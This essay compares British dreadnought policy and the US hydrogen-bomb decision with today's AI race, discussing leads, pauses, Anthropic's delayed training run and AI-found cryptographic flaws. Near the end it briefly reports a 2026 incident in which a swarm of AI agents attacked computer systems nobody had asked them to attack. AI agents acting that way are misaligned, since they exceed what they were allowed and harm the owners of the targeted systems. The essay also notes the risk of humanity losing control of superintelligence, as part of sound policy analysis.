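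Later evidence mostly supports York's case. He thought the Soviets might have learned from the radioactive debris of the 1952 test, which now seems unlikely. But Russian records suggest that the power of the American test of March 1954 persuaded Soviet designers to concentrate on a two-stage bomb, which they tested 21 months later. If the first American test had taken place between September 1955 and April 1956 and had the same effect, a similar interval would put the Soviet bomb between June 1957 and January 1958, which agrees with York's estimate. However, some Soviet designers had been arguing for a two-stage bomb since 1952, so the Soviets might have built one sooner without an American example.

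York was probably right that waiting would not have led to disaster. Even if the Soviet Union had been five months ahead in 1956, it could have built only a few hydrogen bombs in that time, while the United States had thousands of fission bombs. But avoiding disaster depended on the United States continuing its research. Sakharov's belief that Stalin would have ignored American restraint does not weaken York's argument, because York had already assumed that Stalin would.

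### Proposals to stop testing

In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel of five consultants on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman. Its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. By then the United States had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb and planned to test it on 1 November. In May the panel agreed to recommend postponing the test, and Bush put the idea to Acheson in person.

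Bush had a constitutional and a strategic argument for delaying the test. The country would elect a new president on 4 November, and he thought it wrong to leave that person in a more dangerous world without any say in the decision. A delay would also allow the United States to propose to the Soviet Union that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Each could detect the other's tests from a distance, so the agreement would not need inspectors on Soviet territory.

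This proposal was narrower than Fermi and Rabi's pledge of 1949, which would have covered development as well as testing. Governments could have kept designing weapons under a test ban, but the ban could have stopped the hydrogen bomb almost as effectively, because only a test could show whether a design worked.

The panel finished its report around the beginning of September. It warned that a successful American test would make the Soviets work harder, partly by proving that the bomb was possible. It also argued that America and its allies had more targets suited to hydrogen bombs, and that the Soviets, who had less nuclear material, could cause more destruction with it by making hydrogen bombs. The panel thought the United States had enough of a lead in fission bombs to risk a delay, and that it would be hard to reverse course after a test.

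Paul Nitze made the main case against the panel. He argued that if a ban favoured the United States, the Soviets would use it to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside, and was sure that the Soviets would refuse inspectors. He hoped that an American lead in hydrogen bombs would frighten them into a disarmament agreement. There was still no such agreement when the Soviets tested their own two-stage bomb three years later.

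The proposal had almost no support in Washington. Some of those who had opposed the bomb in 1949 had left the government, and others now favoured it. In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, rejected the proposal at a National Security Council meeting, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. He would have accepted a delay of a few days if someone had found a technical reason, but the weather at the test site suited the planned date, and the test went ahead.

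Nobody put the proposal to the Soviet Union, so we can't tell from its failure whether Stalin would have agreed. If Sakharov judged him correctly, he probably would not have. But the United States would have risked less than Nitze feared, because it already had a working design and had nearly finished the device. If the Soviets had gone ahead with their test in August 1953, the Americans could have responded far sooner than in York's cases, where they still had to discover how to build the bomb. Nitze could not have known how far behind the Soviets were, and officials in 1952 feared that they might be level, but a finished device was good insurance even if they were.

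After the large American test of March 1954, the government considered stopping all nuclear tests, but the military again opposed the idea. In a memorandum of 30 April, *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954), the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the United States had an advantage of "indeterminate" size. They argued that a pause would seem to preserve this advantage, but that Soviet theorists would keep working until they reached the American level. The Soviet Union could then break the agreement, test its designs and wipe out the American lead.

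The chiefs were certain that the Soviets would cheat and deny it even when faced with scientific evidence. They also expected a halt to testing to lead to pressure for further limits before any general disarmament agreement existed. They thought a halt would bring only temporary political benefits and do military damage that would probably be permanent.

The chiefs were right that theory could advance without Soviet tests. Soviet designers found their two-stage method in March and April 1954, while the chiefs were considering the question. But those designers were responding to an American test, which suggests that continuing to test could also help a rival catch up. The chiefs did not consider that American theorists would also keep working during a pause. They also did not estimate how long the lead would last without a pause, which turned out to be another 19 months.

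The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union abandoned the pause in September 1961 and exploded a 50-megaton bomb the following month. This was much as the chiefs had predicted, except that the Soviet government announced its decision and the United States resumed testing within about two weeks. A rival can end a moratorium at any time, but it cannot easily do so in secret if the other side can detect the explosions. The leader is then in danger only if it has let its own preparations lapse.

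### When waiting is safe

Whether a leader can safely wait depends on whether it can detect the rival's move in time, whether it can build faster, and whether the first few units of the new weapon could decide a war. The table shows how the two cases score on each.

| Condition | Dreadnought | Hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| The leader sees the rival's move in time | Yes | Only partly, and by luck |
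| The leader can build faster | Yes in numbers, if it orders gun mountings early | Yes in production, uncertain in invention |
| The first few units do not decide a war | Yes for one or two ships, doubtful for four | Yes for a few bombs, no for about 50 |

Britain could watch foreign shipyards and read foreign budgets, and the Germans took more than two years to finish a battleship after laying its keel. When British observers misjudged German progress in 1909, they overestimated it. The United States knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb until the test of August 1953. That test happened to come 27 months before the full weapon, but the Americans had needed 33 months from Truman's decision to their own first test. Waiting for a visible sign would therefore have made them slightly late unless they had kept up their research.

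Greater resources were also more useful to Britain than to the United States. Britain knew how to build a dreadnought and could add shipyards and orders. The United States could make far more bombs than the Soviet Union once it had a design, but it could not be sure that spending more would produce one.

A single German dreadnought could not have defeated the British fleet, but four might have been dangerous if Britain had built none. *Jane's* rated a dreadnought as worth two or three pre-dreadnoughts, so Germany's first four, together with its 20 recent pre-dreadnoughts, would have equalled 28 to 32 pre-dreadnoughts. Britain had 32 recent ones, so its lead would then have depended on ships from before 1899. It therefore needed to have its own dreadnoughts ready before Germany finished all four.

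A few Soviet hydrogen bombs would not have won a war either, because the United States could have retaliated with its fission bombs. RAND thought that about 50 would be enough to stop American industry from mobilising. Britain could answer German dreadnoughts by building more of its own, but the United States could not protect its cities from 50 hydrogen bombs by building 500, whether it tested the weapon first or second.

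## How far the two cases apply to leading AI developers

Some of the people who run or oversee AI development argue much as McMahon did in 1949. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's shorter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also reports that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans.

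### Lessons from earlier races

People who look to the history of weapons for lessons about AI usually choose the atomic bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that make this comparison, covering the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison between very different technologies can still supply concepts and show which policies would fail. Dreadnought and the hydrogen bomb can be useful in the same limited way. They also raise the question of whether a leader should build a technology that undercuts its own lead. The first atomic bomb did not raise this question,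 because in 1945 the United States had no lead in older nuclear weapons to undercut.

Countries have also sped up work on dangerous weapons to beat rivals who were not racing. Scientists urged the United States to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a large programme. In the late 1950s the United States sped up its missile programme because American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. American intelligence found four in 1961, when the United States had about 40. Governments can also underestimate how soon a rival will have a weapon, as American and British intelligence did with the first Soviet fission bomb.

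### How close the challengers are

AI developers have much shorter head starts than Britain had with Dreadnought or the United States had with the hydrogen bomb. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Britain had the only dreadnoughts in Europe for nearly three years, and the American lead in hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry lasted about 21 months.

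The inevitability premise is convincing when one leading American company applies it to another, because their capabilities are so close. If Anthropic stopped, its competitors already have the knowledge, money and chips to build something similar within months. The Admiralty could not have said the same of any foreign navy in 1905.

The premise that a rival would get there anyway is less convincing when Americans apply it to China. Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Chinese companies could make excellent models even if the government has not decided to pursue superintelligence. They could also stay close behind the Americans without being able or willing to reach it first. A follower that gets there six months after the leader may be following the leader's example, so its success would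 not show that it would have done the same without the leader.

Chinese companies may also depend directly on American models. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggested that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation (training one model on the answers of another) harder. This is only a forum commenter's reading, but if it is right, American companies have some control over how fast their Chinese rivals move.

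In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States would resume research only if the negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. American officials made no such attempt with the Soviet Union before they tested the hydrogen bomb in 1952.

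### What being second would cost

Rendall and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* among the works arguing that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. They also cite James Fearon, who thinks a country could protect its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Nobody can settle this from experience, since no country has had such a system.

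The leader would find it hard to wait safely, because it might not see a rival's move in time. British attachés could count the ships on a slipway, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A company can also keep its best model secret for months. When rivals can hide their progress, a government is likely to prepare for the worst case, as the Admiralty did in 1909.

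A lead could also give developers time for safety work. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Developers would use the time for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. By his own figures, however, the United States is usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A two-year delay would exceed that lead, and a one-year delay might too.

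Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits first, and their governments to then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so an agreement with China is probably essential. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If Lifland is right, even doubling the American lead would not allow enough time for that work.

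Amodei would also keep American controls on exports to China while seeking that agreement. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, is an unpromising precedent for this combination. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see an American offer to slow down the same way if the United States were still holding it back with export controls.

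A bigger lead would not necessarily make the leader safer either. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find a rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even if the fear were groundless, it could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. People who think superintelligence would be decisive have good reason to want it first, but the same reasoning gives a rival good reason to stop them by force.

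### Whether a leader speeds up its rivals

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which nearly denies the premise that leading does not provoke rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too.

The American test of March 1954 helped Soviet designers mainly by showing them that a very powerful bomb was possible. A company that releases an AI model gives away more, because competitors can use the model, find out what it does well and perhaps train their own models on its answers. Investors can also see that there is money to be made. A company that keeps its best model private avoids most of this but gives up the sales.

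Amodei's main defence is that a leader can lead rivals to copy its good practices as well as its speed. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. A White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

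Most of this evidence comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also accepts that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt the bargain, since a company in second place could spread the same practices without pushing the field forward as much. That seems right unless being first makes the example far more persuasive, and nobody has measured whether it does.

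### What an AI company would write off

Britain's accumulated stock was its battleships, which it could not readily turn into dreadnoughts. An AI company's stock consists mainly of chips, data, staff and customers, along with the models it has already trained. A new model lowers the value of the old models but leaves most of the rest intact. The company can usually run it on the same chips, have the same staff improve it and sell it to the same customers. The chips may become more valuable, because each can do more useful work.

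Old models also stay useful for longer than old battleships did in a fleet action. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that if a company waits before using its newest model for research, its staff keep using the previous one, which is "only slightly behind". The pre-dreadnoughts were much further behind Dreadnought.

A change in how companies make AI could cause a larger loss. If someone found a way to train equally good models with far fewer chips, the company with the most chips would lose part of its advantage. If a small number of chips were then enough for anything that mattered, the result would be saturation, as with the hydrogen bomb.

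AI that does research could also reduce the value of a company's staff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think companies will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that they would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. A company that leads because of its staff would undercut its own lead by building such a system if its rivals could soon build one too. If its lead came from chips instead, it would probably gain, since it could run more AI researchers than anyone else.

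The write-off premise is easier to satisfy for ordinary new models than it was for Dreadnought. AI companies have little reason to hold back just to protect what they already own. Their stronger reasons to hold back are safety and the effect on rivals.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement that StanislavKrym quotes. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The delay tested how much a leader loses by waiting. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

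Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that he describes, and could be half of a three-month lead over another American company. But Lifland reports that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only two to three days, based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it can make up most of the lost time.

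These estimates are compatible because they measure different things. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers to a competitor, even if AI as a whole advances almost as fast as before. The delay may be worthwhile for security, but it gives the world very little extra time.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to do research on better ones. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of how much such waits would delay three milestones if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

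| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A repeated wait has a larger effect than a single late start because it slows the research behind every later model. But all of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. The estimates are also less independent than they look, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too.

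Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished training one group of models and would have spent the weeks of the pause refining them anyway. Another expected someone inside the company to speak out if the pause were a sham. Dearnaley listed other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Evaluators working inside the company could help settle the matter if they were free to publish their findings.

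Competitors' responses will be more informative than the length of the delay. When Britain cut its orders for new ships after Dreadnought, Germany increased its own. Dearnaley noted that OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn because of safety problems, so Anthropic was not waiting while its main American competitor rushed ahead. But OpenAI had slowed for its own reasons, so this is not evidence that it would match a voluntary pause.

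### The cryptographic weaknesses

The discovery of weaknesses in internet security tested the other premises. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the flaws do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

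The companies told the US government first and withheld their methods. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), an Axios report reposted on LessWrong, the private discussions had begun in the summer. Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. The report's sources thought that the companies had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

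Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, opposed slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers come to trust a system by trying to break it and failing. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument does not depend on it.

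Goldwasser relies on the inevitability premise, which has some support here. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could probably do so. This resembles 1902 and 1903, when designers in several countries proposed battleships armed only with big guns. But both companies are American, near the front of the field and likely to use similar methods, so their success is weaker evidence of when someone in China would make the same discovery.

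If the companies had made their main progress by the summer of 2026, and Chinese models were six to twelve months behind in mathematics as well as overall, someone in China might be able to repeat the work between about the start and the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so they might finish just in time, but many other organisations are likely to take longer.

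Being first is also more useful here than it was with the hydrogen bomb. The United States could not make its cities safe by discovering how to build the bomb, but a company that finds a flaw in a code can replace the code. This is a strong argument for looking for weaknesses, but a weaker one for developing them into working attacks, since defenders may need to know only which systems to replace. The government's request for a pause could therefore make sense even if Goldwasser is right about looking for weaknesses.

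Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research does not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Even if that is true, continuing the research could help adversaries make those discoveries sooner, much as the American ideas that Klaus Fuchs passed on helped start the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. Stolen work on encryption could be more useful than those ideas were, because the thief might get a method that already works.

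The announcement may also have helped rivals a little. By advising everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, the government and the companies suggested that older systems had weaknesses AI could find. They could hardly have avoided this, because they could not persuade people to replace the old systems without giving a reason. Keeping quiet about a shared weakness, as a government can sometimes do about a weapon, would have left its own citizens exposed.

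### Where AI differs most

The Admiralty and Truman each made one decision for a whole country, whereas American AI companies decide separately and compete with one another. If Anthropic falls behind OpenAI, it may lose a lot of money, but that would not put the United States behind China. An executive who says that the country must not come second may be describing the company's interests rather than the country's. The government could remove much of the competitive pressure by slowing all American companies at once. Amodei notes that the companies would face legal difficulties in arranging some kinds of slowdown themselves and would need the government's support.

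The US government already has some influence of this kind. VandeHei (2026), who wrote the Axios report on encryption, compared the arrangement between the companies and the National Security Agency to a secret regulatory regime. According to interstice's summary, the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. Secret control could slow the leading developers, but it would do little to reassure China, which could not see it.

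Software is also far easier to steal than a battleship. If Germany had stolen Dreadnought's plans, it would still have needed a shipyard, heavy guns and more than two years to build the ship. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. A leader that goes first therefore creates something a rival can steal, and could lose its head start overnight. Toby Ord, whose Manhattan Project study is reviewed by Hatz, doubts that secrecy can protect a long lead. He argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research. These risks are a good reason for a leader to secure its models before it trains better ones, as Anthropic said it was doing.

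Unlike Dreadnought, AI can also speed up the development of its successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The effect of this on a head start depends on whether the follower speeds up too. In an invented example, a leader is ahead by three months of work at the old pace, and a year then passes. The table gives the gap in the same unit, and the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current position.

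| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap after a year | Time for the follower to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3 months |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 months |

If AI helps only the leader, the lead grows fivefold in a year and being second becomes a serious disadvantage. If it helps both equally, the leader is no further ahead and has half as long before the follower catches up. A follower with models only a few months old would probably get most of the benefit, unless it lacked the chips to use them. The first company to have self-improving AI is therefore not guaranteed to pull away, but everyone has less time to notice a rival's progress and respond, which makes the old British policy of waiting and then overtaking harder to follow.

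The greatest difference is that an AI system could harm even the developer that wins the race to build it, whereas Dreadnought could not act on its own against the Royal Navy. Rendall and colleagues argue that rivals racing to build superintelligence would be tempted to neglect safety, and that humanity could lose control of what they built. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

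A careful developer can use this danger as an argument for going first. Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave an example in which AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if anyone else does. He argued that the careful company should not stop unilaterally on those figures.

His example ignores how the company's participation may affect the others. Suppose it has an even chance of winning the race. The chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent if it races and 60 per cent if it stops. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and hurrying lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points whoever wins, racing also gives 60 per cent and is no safer than stopping.
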